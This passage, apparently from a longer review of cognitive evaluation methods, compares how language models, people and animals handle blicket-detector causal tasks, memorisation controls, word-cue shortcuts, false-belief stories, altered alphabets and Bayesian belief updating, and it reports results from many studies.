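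Preschoolers readily inferred the conjunctive rule when the training supported it, but adults tended to assume the disjunctive one. Adults have more experience of causes that work alone, which may have given them a stronger prior that took more evidence to change. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), four-year-olds who explored freely performed about as many actions on average with conjunctive machines (12.45) as with disjunctive ones (12.39).

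### Blicket tests on language models

Early models did badly on these tasks. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that LaMDA, a Google conversational model, scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on the conjunctive and disjunctive problems, compared with 3.42 on a simple problem about gears. The paper suggests that this kind of learning may require exploring the world and can't come from language alone.

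*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) used prompts that asked whether a checkerboard machine resembled a striped machine or a dotted one. In half of the conditions, earlier examples showed that the striped machine was conjunctive and the dotted one disjunctive. In the other half, the examples left this ambiguous. The ambiguous conditions are a useful control, because a model that confidently picks the same machine with or without informative examples isn't using them.

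GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game in which a model puts objects on a machine, takes them off and reads whether the light is on. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably identified disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, and did worse with more objects. The bias toward disjunctive rules persisted across model families, sizes and prompting methods. The researchers also gave models the fixed trials from the Lucas experiment, so that no model could fail by choosing poor tests. The models' answers resembled adults' more than children's.

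GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have inherited the adult bias from human writing. A more specific possibility is that the models recognised the task. The prompts used the word "blicket", which appears mainly in reports of these experiments, and in the classic version any blicket lights the box. The word alone could therefore make a disjunctive answer more likely. A tester could measure this effect by rerunning the prompts with only the noun changed.

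In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used the name "nexioms" instead. Two of the four objects were nexioms, and the learner had to identify both the nexioms and the rule. The table shows how often adults and models got both right when they chose their own tests, and how many tests they used when they succeeded on the conjunctive rule.

| Learner | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule | Tests per conjunctive success |
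|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

The gap between the rules remained without the word "blicket", so the word can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, which also counts against the idea that a model can't learn to do this from text. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models generally fell short of the "top" human explorers, but they selected those people for having perfect scores. The model results are also less precise than 24 trials would suggest, because the trials were six arrangements of the objects, each run four times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly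 deterministic.

Other researchers have tested the reasoning behind backwards blocking in a more familiar form, called explaining away. If either of two causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present should make the other less likely. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, found this pattern in GPT-4o and Claude but not in Gemini-Pro or GPT-3.5. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than 20 models on 11 judgments of this kind and found that most didn't share people's tendency to explain away too weakly. In these tasks the learner already knows what causes what, whereas a child with a blicket detector has to find that out.

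### Choosing a test and drawing a conclusion

A model that explores for itself can give a wrong answer because it ran uninformative tests or because it misread good ones. In Samiei and colleagues' study, 102 adults chose their own tests and another 102 each watched one explorer's tests and results, so both groups had the same evidence. On conjunctive machines, 69% of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. An explorer can test their own ideas, while an observer may not know why a test was worth running. The study had no observer condition for models, but a tester could add one by giving one model the complete record of another's tests.

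The tester can also check whether a model collected enough evidence. With four objects and two possible rules, Samiei and colleagues start from 2⁴ × 2 = 32 hypotheses and, after each test, remove those that the result contradicts. If several remain when the model stops, it stopped too soon or chose poor tests. If only one remains and the model gives a different answer, it drew the wrong conclusion.

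When two of the four objects are nexioms, eight tests are always enough. The learner first tries each object alone. If the rule is disjunctive, exactly two of them turn on the machine. If none does, the learner tries each set of three, and the machine stays off whenever the object left out is a nexiom. These extra tests partly explain why conjunctive rules take longer to find, even for a learner with no bias against them.

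*Failing to Falsify* (2026) has a model alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, which makes it easier to see where the model goes wrong. The tester gets a guess after every result, and the model can't fail by stopping early.

In more complex tasks, agents have failed both at designing experiments and at drawing conclusions from evidence. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Shen (2026) gave agents unfamiliar causal systems whose variable names gave no hint of the answer. Of the errors that Shen could attribute, 94.4% in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones came from designing experiments rather than from drawing conclusions. But in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents investigating faults in simulated gene-regulation networks sometimes obtained the evidence they needed and still did not reach the right causal conclusion. They could also repair a network without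 being able to explain what was wrong with it, so checking only the repair would have overestimated their understanding.

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the disjunctive bias without retraining the model. They had it generate distinct hypotheses, treated these as equally likely, and told it to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. When it started with enough hypotheses, GPT-4o explored better in a game with eight objects and did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones. The model generated the hypotheses itself, so it probably failed earlier because of which possibilities it considered, not because it couldn't represent a conjunctive rule.

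## Ruling out memory of the test and word statistics

A model given a blicket problem may recognise it and repeat the published result instead of working from the evidence. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* borrows Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model hasn't seen the exact question but pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. A model may also pass a test entirely new to it if the wording of the questions gives away the answers. Animals in experiments have often learned the answers instead of the task, and most of the controls researchers use to detect this have an equivalent for models.

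### Matching pictures without the sample

In 1967, Farrer trained three chimpanzees on 24 problems. In each problem, they saw a picture (the sample) and had to pick the same picture from four choices. Each set of choices always had the same correct answer, so the chimpanzees never needed the sample, and they learned separate rules instead of matching. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) reports that they memorised all 24 problems, not 17, as *Position* says. They could pick the right picture even when Farrer left out the sample. Randomising the order of the problems made no difference, but the chimpanzees did worse when Farrer replaced the pictures with their mirror images.

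Bruner and colleagues used the same check on rhesus monkeys, which had to choose correctly to avoid a weak electric shock. When the sample is removed, a monkey that matches pictures should drop to chance, while one that has memorised the answers should do as well as before. Of 21 monkeys trained on 40 two-choice problems with fixed answers, 11 had memorised the answers and 10 were matching. Both groups took about the same number of trials to learn, so neither accuracy nor learning speed would have distinguished them. With only 10 problems, all five monkeys tested memorised the answers. After long practice on 200 four-choice problems, another monkey got 98% right without the samples.

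The solution was full counterbalancing, in which each problem appears in every possible version, so that no picture or position is correct more often than another. None of the 13 monkeys that trained only on such problems, in random order, memorised them. When Bruner and colleagues balanced only some of the problems, monkeys matched on the balanced ones and memorised others. An animal that knows just 14 of 40 two-choice answers and guesses the rest will get about 27 right, which is significantly better than chance. A tester therefore has to check scores on individual problems as well as the average score.

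Deleting the evidence from a language model's prompt is equivalent to leaving out the sample. In full counterbalancing, each depot, scanner, accuracy and order of reports occurs equally often with each answer. The chimpanzee results showed that shuffling the order of the questions is not enough.

### From memorising to a rule

Deleting the evidence may not catch a model that has memorised the whole prompt, because the shortened prompt no longer matches the memorised one. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) describes a different check, which Anthony Wright used in a 1997 experiment. Three cartoons of an apple, a duck and grapes can form 12 different matching displays. Wright trained pigeons on six of them and tested them on the other six. A pigeon that had learned "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" should have done well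 on the new displays. Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all before choosing did not, which suggests that they had memorised each display as a whole. Pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times learned to match and could also do so with new pictures.

The number of training pictures can also affect what pigeons learn. *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons* (Daniel, Cook and Katz, 2015) summarises a 2008 study by Bodily and colleagues that began with three pictures and doubled the set eight times, to 768. After each stage, the pigeons had to match new pictures that they saw only once. Their accuracy on these rose from chance (50%) to over 80%, about the same as on familiar pictures. *Position* describes the change as a switch from memorising, for instance with a set of 24 pictures, to following a rule.

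The pigeons also got more practice as the set grew. Katz and colleagues report a control for this from a related task, in which pigeons judged whether two pictures were the same. Some pigeons trained on the same eight pictures throughout and were tested on new pictures at the same points in training as pigeons whose set grew. The pigeons with eight pictures never learned to judge the new ones, but those with a growing set judged new pictures as accurately as familiar ones by the time the set reached 256.

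Katz and colleagues count a rule as fully learned only if an animal does as well on new pictures as on old ones. If it gets 90% of the old ones right and 70% of the new ones, where chance is 50%, it may be applying the rule half the time and guessing the other half, or it may be responding to new pictures because they resemble old ones. But *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that pigeons tend to be wary of new things and usually match them less accurately at first, so novelty can lower their score even if they have learned the rule.

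### Making a test new to a model

Researchers can find pigeons that have never seen a matching task, but no language model is naive in this way. A tester can choose a model whose training data predates the test, or one with public training data that the tester can search. Even then, the training data will include descriptions of many similar problems.

Looking only at first trials is easier with models than with animals. Because a model's weights stay fixed, every new conversation is a first trial. But the model's training may have included the equivalent of thousands of trials.

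The closest equivalent of enlarging the pigeons' picture set is to fine-tune a model on increasingly varied problems and test it on a new kind after each stage. Park and colleagues fine-tuned models on one kind of problem at a time and saw only small gains on the others, much as pigeons trained on a few pictures fail with new ones.

A tester who can't control a model's training data has to change the test instead. Filling in the details at random makes each prompt new and keeps the tester's expectations out of the wording. But if the story is familiar, the model may still be able to give the usual answer, even with new names and numbers. Invented words can help. For example, the experimenter might take a "dax" out of the box instead of a stone, with the prompt stating whether a dax rattles.

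Altering the rules is a stronger check, because it makes the remembered answer wrong. Suppose a researcher writes a prompt that describes the fifth chimpanzee experiment with the same ratios as before, 9:1 for the rattle and 3:1 for the peanuts. In the prompt, the rattling box may hold an apple as well as whatever the experimenter takes out. In the altered version, the stones are made of sponge and the leaves are made of tin.

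| Object from the rattling box | Repeat the published result | Bayesian weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stone | Switch | Switch (0.75) |
| Ordinary leaf | Stay | Stay (0.75) |
| Sponge stone | Switch | Stay (0.75) |
| Tin leaf | Stay | Switch (0.75) |

Keeping the items secret also prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still get them right for the wrong reason. François Chollet wrote 1,000 visual puzzles for the ARC test and published only 800 of them. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of 100 puzzles, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities* also reports a test of o3 and two other reasoning models on simpler puzzles of the same type. When the models got a puzzle right, they stated a correct, intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other rules were wrong or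 fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. The models may not have used the rules they stated, so the 70% is only a rough guide to how often they used a shortcut.

### The same words with different evidence

A tester can make it much harder for a model to answer from wording alone by writing prompts that use the same words but differ in what the evidence shows. In the parcel problem, North (90% accurate) reports depot A and South (75% accurate) reports depot B. Suppose North's display is random without power, South runs on a battery, and the power failed that day and stayed off. The answer then depends on whether North made its report before or after the failure.

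| Sentence in the prompt | Ignore North if the power failed at all | Ignore North if the sentence says "after" | Assume events happened in the order told | Bayesian weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North reported A after the power failed | B | B | A | B (0.75) |
| The power failed after North reported A | B | B | B | A (0.75) |
| North reported A before the power failed | B | A | A | A (0.75) |
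| The power failed before North reported A | B | A | B | B (0.75) |

Each shortcut gets two of the four right. The first two sentences contain the same words, so a program that only counts words can't tell them apart. One that also counts pairs of neighbouring words can, because "after the" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. The tester could make this harder by replacing "before" and "after" with a randomly chosen time for each event.

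Removing one surface cue can create another. *Position* describes how Brannon and Terrace (2000) ran into this when testing whether macaques can tell how many shapes are in a picture. More shapes usually cover more area, so they kept the total area the same. But this made the shapes smaller when there were more of them, so a monkey could use their size instead of counting them. They varied the sizes to break that link, and used seven sets of pictures in all to address the alternatives to counting.

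### Predicting the answers from word counts

A tester can check whether such cues remain by training a simple program to predict the answers from the wording, as Chan and colleagues did with their clues. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, did this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including tests of causal, moral and legal reasoning. They used logistic regression, which predicts the answer to a question by adding up a weight for each of its features. The features were mostly counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words, plus measures such as readability. None of these would let the program do the reasoning that the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

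They scored the programs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (share correct − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

On a two-choice test where guessing gets half the answers right, a κ of 0.2 means 60% correct and a κ of 0.6 means 80%. The programs exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, a legal test about corporate lobbying and a test of spatial reasoning, they consistently exceeded 0.6.

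That doesn't show that language models use the same cues. The programs learned the cues from labelled questions in each benchmark. A language model that gets a question without examples can use them only if it learned them in training, perhaps from the benchmark itself or from similar tasks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared how well 44 language models did on questions that the programs got right and on questions that the programs got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions that the programs got right, but the evidence was only moderate (adjusted p-values between 0.05 and 0.1). Those questions may also have been easier for other reasons, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

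Changing the word cues in a test would show more clearly whether a model relies on them. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that BERT, an earlier language model, had used words such as "not" to pick the right answer in a test of argument comprehension. When they rewrote the questions so that these words no longer helped, models did poorly.

A program that looks only at short runs of words may do no better than chance on a new set of prompts that still contains more complicated cues.

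### The dispute over false beliefs

In a false-belief task, one character puts an object somewhere, another moves it, and the subject has to say where the first character thinks it is. In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that the ability to reason about other people's beliefs may have emerged spontaneously in large language models. Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed when he made trivial changes to the tasks. One such change might let the first character watch the move through a window. If a model still predicts that he will look in the old place, it is probably repeating the answer from the familiar story, though it may instead have failed to work out what he could see.

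In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on matched stories. In one, David leaves some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In the matching version, David is there when she moves it. Every story mentions both places twice, and the researchers varied which one came first and which came last. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. The 12 stories, in 16 versions each, made 192 passages.

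For 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, the average model 56.4%, and people 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Trott and colleagues didn't test the strongest closed models, which may do much better.

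The final sentence sometimes said where David "thinks" the wine is and sometimes where he "looks for" it. "Thinks" made both people and models more likely to choose the old place, perhaps because people often use the word for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. The old place is the correct answer when David has missed the move, so a test that used only those stories and always said "thinks" would overstate how well a model tracks beliefs. Including stories in which he sees the move corrects for this.

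The word "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected the average model, so people could have picked up this effect from word statistics alone. But whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the models. Learning from text, at least as these models do it, therefore doesn't fully account for how people do the task.

Trott and colleagues used open-weight models partly because contamination is almost impossible to detect in closed ones. An earlier study introduced their passages in 2023, but most of the models came out later and may have been trained on them. Contamination would normally raise a model's score, so it is unlikely to explain the models' shortfall.

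### Altered alphabets

In one kind of letter puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on puzzles like this and on several other kinds of analogy, which they took as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy. But the alphabet is very common in training data, so GPT-3 may have relied on familiar sequences of letters.

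*Response* (2023) tested this with a shuffled alphabet that began x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, which the prompt gave in full. In that alphabet, if xyl changes to xyk, then bfz should change to bft. Some problems also used steps of two letters instead of one. The paper concludes that the original claims about GPT-3 may not hold up.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell extended the test with several altered alphabets, including some made of symbols, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse with these than with the normal alphabet, while people did about equally well with both. To check whether the models understood the altered alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came before or after a given one, and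 the models usually answered correctly.

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the difficulty came from counting. In a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models are known to count poorly. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people when it could run code to count, but did about as badly as in the earlier studies when it couldn't.

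The high scores on Lewis and Mitchell's check don't rule out counting as the difficulty, because a whole problem takes several steps. If a model finds the next letter 95% of the time and a problem needs six such steps, it will get all six right only about 74% of the time. But code can do more than count, so success with code doesn't show that counting was the only difficulty. A better control would require the same number of steps through the shuffled alphabet without any analogy. It would also help to number the letters in the prompt. If a model then solved the analogies without code, the difficulty was probably in finding the letters' positions.

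These disputes mostly concern models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The alterations also become less useful as models become familiar with them. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning* uses the same shuffled alphabet for all its problems, and later models could learn that alphabet from published copies. A new shuffle for each problem would avoid this.

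People's scores help to show whether an alteration made a test harder in general. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% in the version with sponge stones and tin leaves. If people's accuracy falls by the same amount, the altered story may just be harder to follow. If people still get 95%, the alteration is harder for the model than for people, but the model may be misreading the altered rules rather than failing to weigh the evidence. The tester should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a tin leaf could have made the rattle. If the model answers yes but still stays with the rattling box, it has understood the altered rule without using it to revise its belief.

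## Measuring how far a belief moves

A model can give the right answer for the right reason and still respond badly to whatever it learns next. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability, and every probability is equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives this chance of heads on the next toss:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4 and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 in both cases. If the next sixteen tosses include twelve heads, the first prediction rises to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second to 33/58, or 0.57. The two beliefs had the same content but different weight, like the estimates of the two people drawing balls from an urn.

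### Weight in observations

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the weight of beliefs about a coin in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They set each belief by one of six routes, four of which used text:

- a record of every toss in order
- a summary of the same tosses, giving only the numbers of heads and tails
- a report from a source of stated accuracy that heads has a certain probability
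- an instruction to assume a certain probability.

The other two methods changed the model's internal activity directly, one by adding a pattern to it and the other by copying part of it from a long record into a short one.

The researchers then added new tosses and asked again. They varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the m new tosses (κ), and fitted this equation to the answers:

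answer = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is how strongly the old evidence still affects the answer, and S is how strongly the new tosses affect it. The weight of the old belief, measured in new tosses, is

w = m·a/S

A Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 16 × 64/16 = 64. A stronger prior, or a habit of squeezing every stated probability towards the middle, would shrink a and S by the same factor and leave w at 64. This makes w a better measure than the size of a single change, which depends on both the prior and the squeezing.

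A record and its summary contain the same evidence about the coin, so each should count as 64 tosses. The table shows how many tosses each counted as when the models answered without reasoning first. The models answered two questions, one about the probability of heads on the next toss and one about the expected number of heads in the next hundred. Both answers should give the same estimate.

| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
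|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 13 | not readable | not readable |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

The models treated the records as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summaries as worth 9 to 151. The correct value was 64, and larger models came no closer to it. On the next-toss question, the three largest models gave records and summaries similar weights, but those weights were a third to a half of what they should have been.

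The same problem appears in a comparison that doesn't require fitting an equation. For the six smaller models, Li and colleagues paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced nearly the same next-toss estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3 32B, it moved about equally far after both.

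The layout of the new tosses mattered too. When Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next toss in the sequence, sixteen new tosses changed its prediction if they were on a separate line, but not if they continued the line of the old record. To test whether a model resists updating, a tester should therefore present the same evidence in several forms.

### Counting before answering

The difference almost disappeared when Li and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5-122B write out their reasoning before answering the next-toss question. In either form, 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67. In 94 to 99% of cases with new tosses, the models wrote down the old and new counts, added them and calculated the proportion from the total.

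The models sometimes miscounted. Qwen3 32B once found 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. When a miscount changed what the answer should be, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that fitted its written count in 179 of 183 cases. These were errors in the content of the belief, and the weight stayed about right. The answers clearly followed the written numbers here, but this doesn't settle whether written reasoning generally reflects the process behind an answer.

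Three stronger closed models did better, although Li and colleagues had to question them in a slightly different format. Gemini 4 Argon gave both a record and a summary a weight of 58 to 64, almost always without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning they couldn't switch off, gave both about 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave a record 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. The open models' large errors are therefore not typical of the strongest models, but at least one strong model still weighs identical evidence differently depending on its form.

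### Changing the answer without any evidence

Steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity, can change the model's prediction without giving it anything more to read. Li and colleagues took the average difference in activity between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it once near the end of a sixteen-toss record. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this changed the prediction for the next toss about as much as a real difference between records would.

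Most of the change disappeared after new evidence. After sixteen more tosses, at most 12% of it remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3 8B, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A passage of the same length about a town library left the change in place, so the new tosses must have removed it.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34 to 61% of the steered change and 29% of the difference between real records. It was the only one of the three models in which most layers carry a running summary forward instead of looking back over the earlier text. That might explain the result, but one model is too few to tell.

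Attempts to add weight alone failed. In Llama, adding the difference in activity between long and short records left a short record worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a long one. Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of their evidence but recalculate its weight from the text each time they answer. This explanation fits the success of written counts and the loss of the steered change, which nothing in the text supported.

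### Readouts that disagree

All of these weights depend on which response the tester measured. Besides asking for an estimate, Li and colleagues had the models continue the sequence and recorded the probability of heads as the next token. A Bayesian would give the same number both ways. The table shows how strongly each readout followed the evidence, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The estimates are for the next hundred tosses.

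| Model and evidence | Next-token probability | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, record of 64 tosses | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reported probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B, record of 64 tosses | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B, reported probability | 0.38 | 0.99 |

Llama's stated estimates suggest that it ignores observations and believes reports, while its next-token probabilities suggest the opposite. The two measures differ less for Qwen3.8-27B, whose stated estimate followed a record almost fully (0.97). This is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single underlying probability predicts strong models' answers better than weak models' answers.

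Next-token probabilities can also mislead because a model divides its probability among different ways of writing the same answer, which Katz calls surface-form competition. If "yes" gets 0.30, "Yes" gets 0.25 and "no" gets 0.45, the most probable token is "no", although the two forms of yes total 0.55. The tester can add up the probabilities of the variants or specify exactly how the answer should begin. Stated probabilities avoid this problem, but Katz cites research showing that the confidence models express often differs from their token probabilities.

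A test that records only the model's choice, as in the parcel problem, misses any change in belief that leaves the choice the same. An action also depends on what the model thinks is worth doing, so two runs with the same belief can end differently, as when Feng's medical models committed to a diagnosis at different points. A tester should therefore measure the belief with the same readout before and after the evidence, then check whether a second readout moves in the same direction.

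### The martingale test

The tests so far of whether a belief moved by the right amount require knowing how strong the evidence is. Another test uses only the pattern of changes in the belief. Before the evidence arrives, a Bayesian's expected future belief must equal their present one. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The parcel problem shows why. Suppose South (75% accurate) has reported depot A, so the probability of A is 0.75, and North (90% accurate) is about to report. North will report A with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, which would raise the probability of A to 0.964. North will report B with probability 0.30, which would lower it to 0.25. The average is 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.75, the same as before North's report. If a model could expect to become more confident whatever North reported, it should already be more confident.

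The average has to cover all the reports that might arrive, weighted by how likely the subject thinks each one is. A tester who always supplies counterevidence will see beliefs fall, but this doesn't violate the rule. A model that never changes its mind passes perfectly, because its future belief always equals its present one. The test can therefore detect predictable changes in belief, but it can't show that a model responds to evidence.

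In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the idea to models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed a model 50 simulated coin tosses and had it generate more. A model learns nothing about the coin from tosses it made up, so its average prediction over many runs should stay the same. Most of the models roughly passed with 25 generated tosses, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common with 100.

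Part of that increase may come from occasional slips, because, as Falck and colleagues point out, even a small chance of a slip adds up over a long sequence. If a model departs from the Bayesian pattern on 1% of tosses, it will do so at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 and in 63% of sequences of 100. They therefore concentrated on short sequences and large violations. They still found such violations when the models had to generate numbers from a bell curve or patients with and without a disease. These models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

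In a later version using ordinary questions, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers still visible. In an example from Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Llama got 78% of common-sense questions right when asked once, but only 50% when asked for a series of answers. Starting the series with five answers it had given independently brought its accuracy back to 78%.

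Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. But less drift didn't always mean better-calibrated probabilities, since a model's predictions can be consistent and still wrong.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes while models reasoned. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, worked through forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then tested whether the current belief predicted the next change:

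change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief

The Martingale Score is β₁, which should be zero. With a score of 0.10, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step than a belief of 0.2, so beliefs tend to become more extreme. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores. On forecasting questions, where the outcomes were known, forecasts tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

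He and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment, similar to confirmation bias in people. The models may instead state their views cautiously at first. Suppose one model's belief stays at 0.8 but its opening sentences sound like 0.7, while another's stays at 0.2 but sounds like 0.3. As each states its view more plainly, the ratings move apart and produce a positive score, although neither belief has changed. Asking for a probability before any reasoning would help separate the two explanations. The three negative scores are also odd, because they all came from instructions to stick to the first opinion, which should have increased entrenchment.

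### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

One way to try to improve how a model weighs evidence is to train it on the answers a Bayesian would give, including the wrong ones. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that another group trained this way to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

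One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another from the flights that users preferred. The assistant's recommendations are sometimes wrong, especially early on, but they reflect what the evidence supports so far. The user's true choice may depend on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet.

The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The first model had learned to imitate the assistant, so some advantage is unsurprising, and its mistakes are more informative. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on true choices.

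To find out where the two models differed, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and put them into the ideal assistant's formula. For the model trained on true choices, this raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so the model had encoded more information about the user than it used. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement rose by only two points.

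They then altered the internal activity to represent a different belief about the user and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52. A model that ignored the new belief would score at most about 0.5. Giving the second model beliefs taken from the first raised its score to 0.61. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them, at least for recommending flights. Park's fine-tuned models carried little over from one task to another, so the improvement may not extend beyond flights.

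### People and models on the same task

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a game in which they had to collect evidence as well as weigh it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the unusual one. A red result favours the pressed button being the unusual one by 1.8:1 (0.9 to 0.5). A green result counts against it by 5:1, so one green nearly cancels three reds.

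An ideal player wins 67.8% of games. The 46 people who each completed 100 games won about 61%, as did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini.

Guiomar and colleagues separated sampling errors from inference errors by having an ideal reasoner draw the conclusion from the evidence each player had collected. The loss from poor sampling is the gap between this combination's score and the ideal player's, and the loss from poor inference is the gap between the combination's score and the real player's. People lost 1.5 percentage points to sampling and 5.8 to inference. Models with extended reasoning lost more to sampling (5.1 points on average) than to inference (2.9). Extended reasoning reduced their inference losses by 10.9 points but their sampling losses by only 3.0.

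The two kinds of action also give different measures of the same belief. The best policy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be the unusual one. After 15 rounds with extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 named had, on average, an 80% probability of being the unusual one given its evidence, but the button it had just pressed had only a 61% probability. A tester who watched only the presses would have underestimated how much GPT-5 had learned.

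The researchers also estimated how each player weighted early and late results. Some were "stubborn", giving too much weight to early rounds, and some were "forgetful", giving too much to recent ones. The best players weighted all rounds nearly equally, and extended reasoning generally moved models closer to equal weighting.

### Departures from Bayes without cue-following

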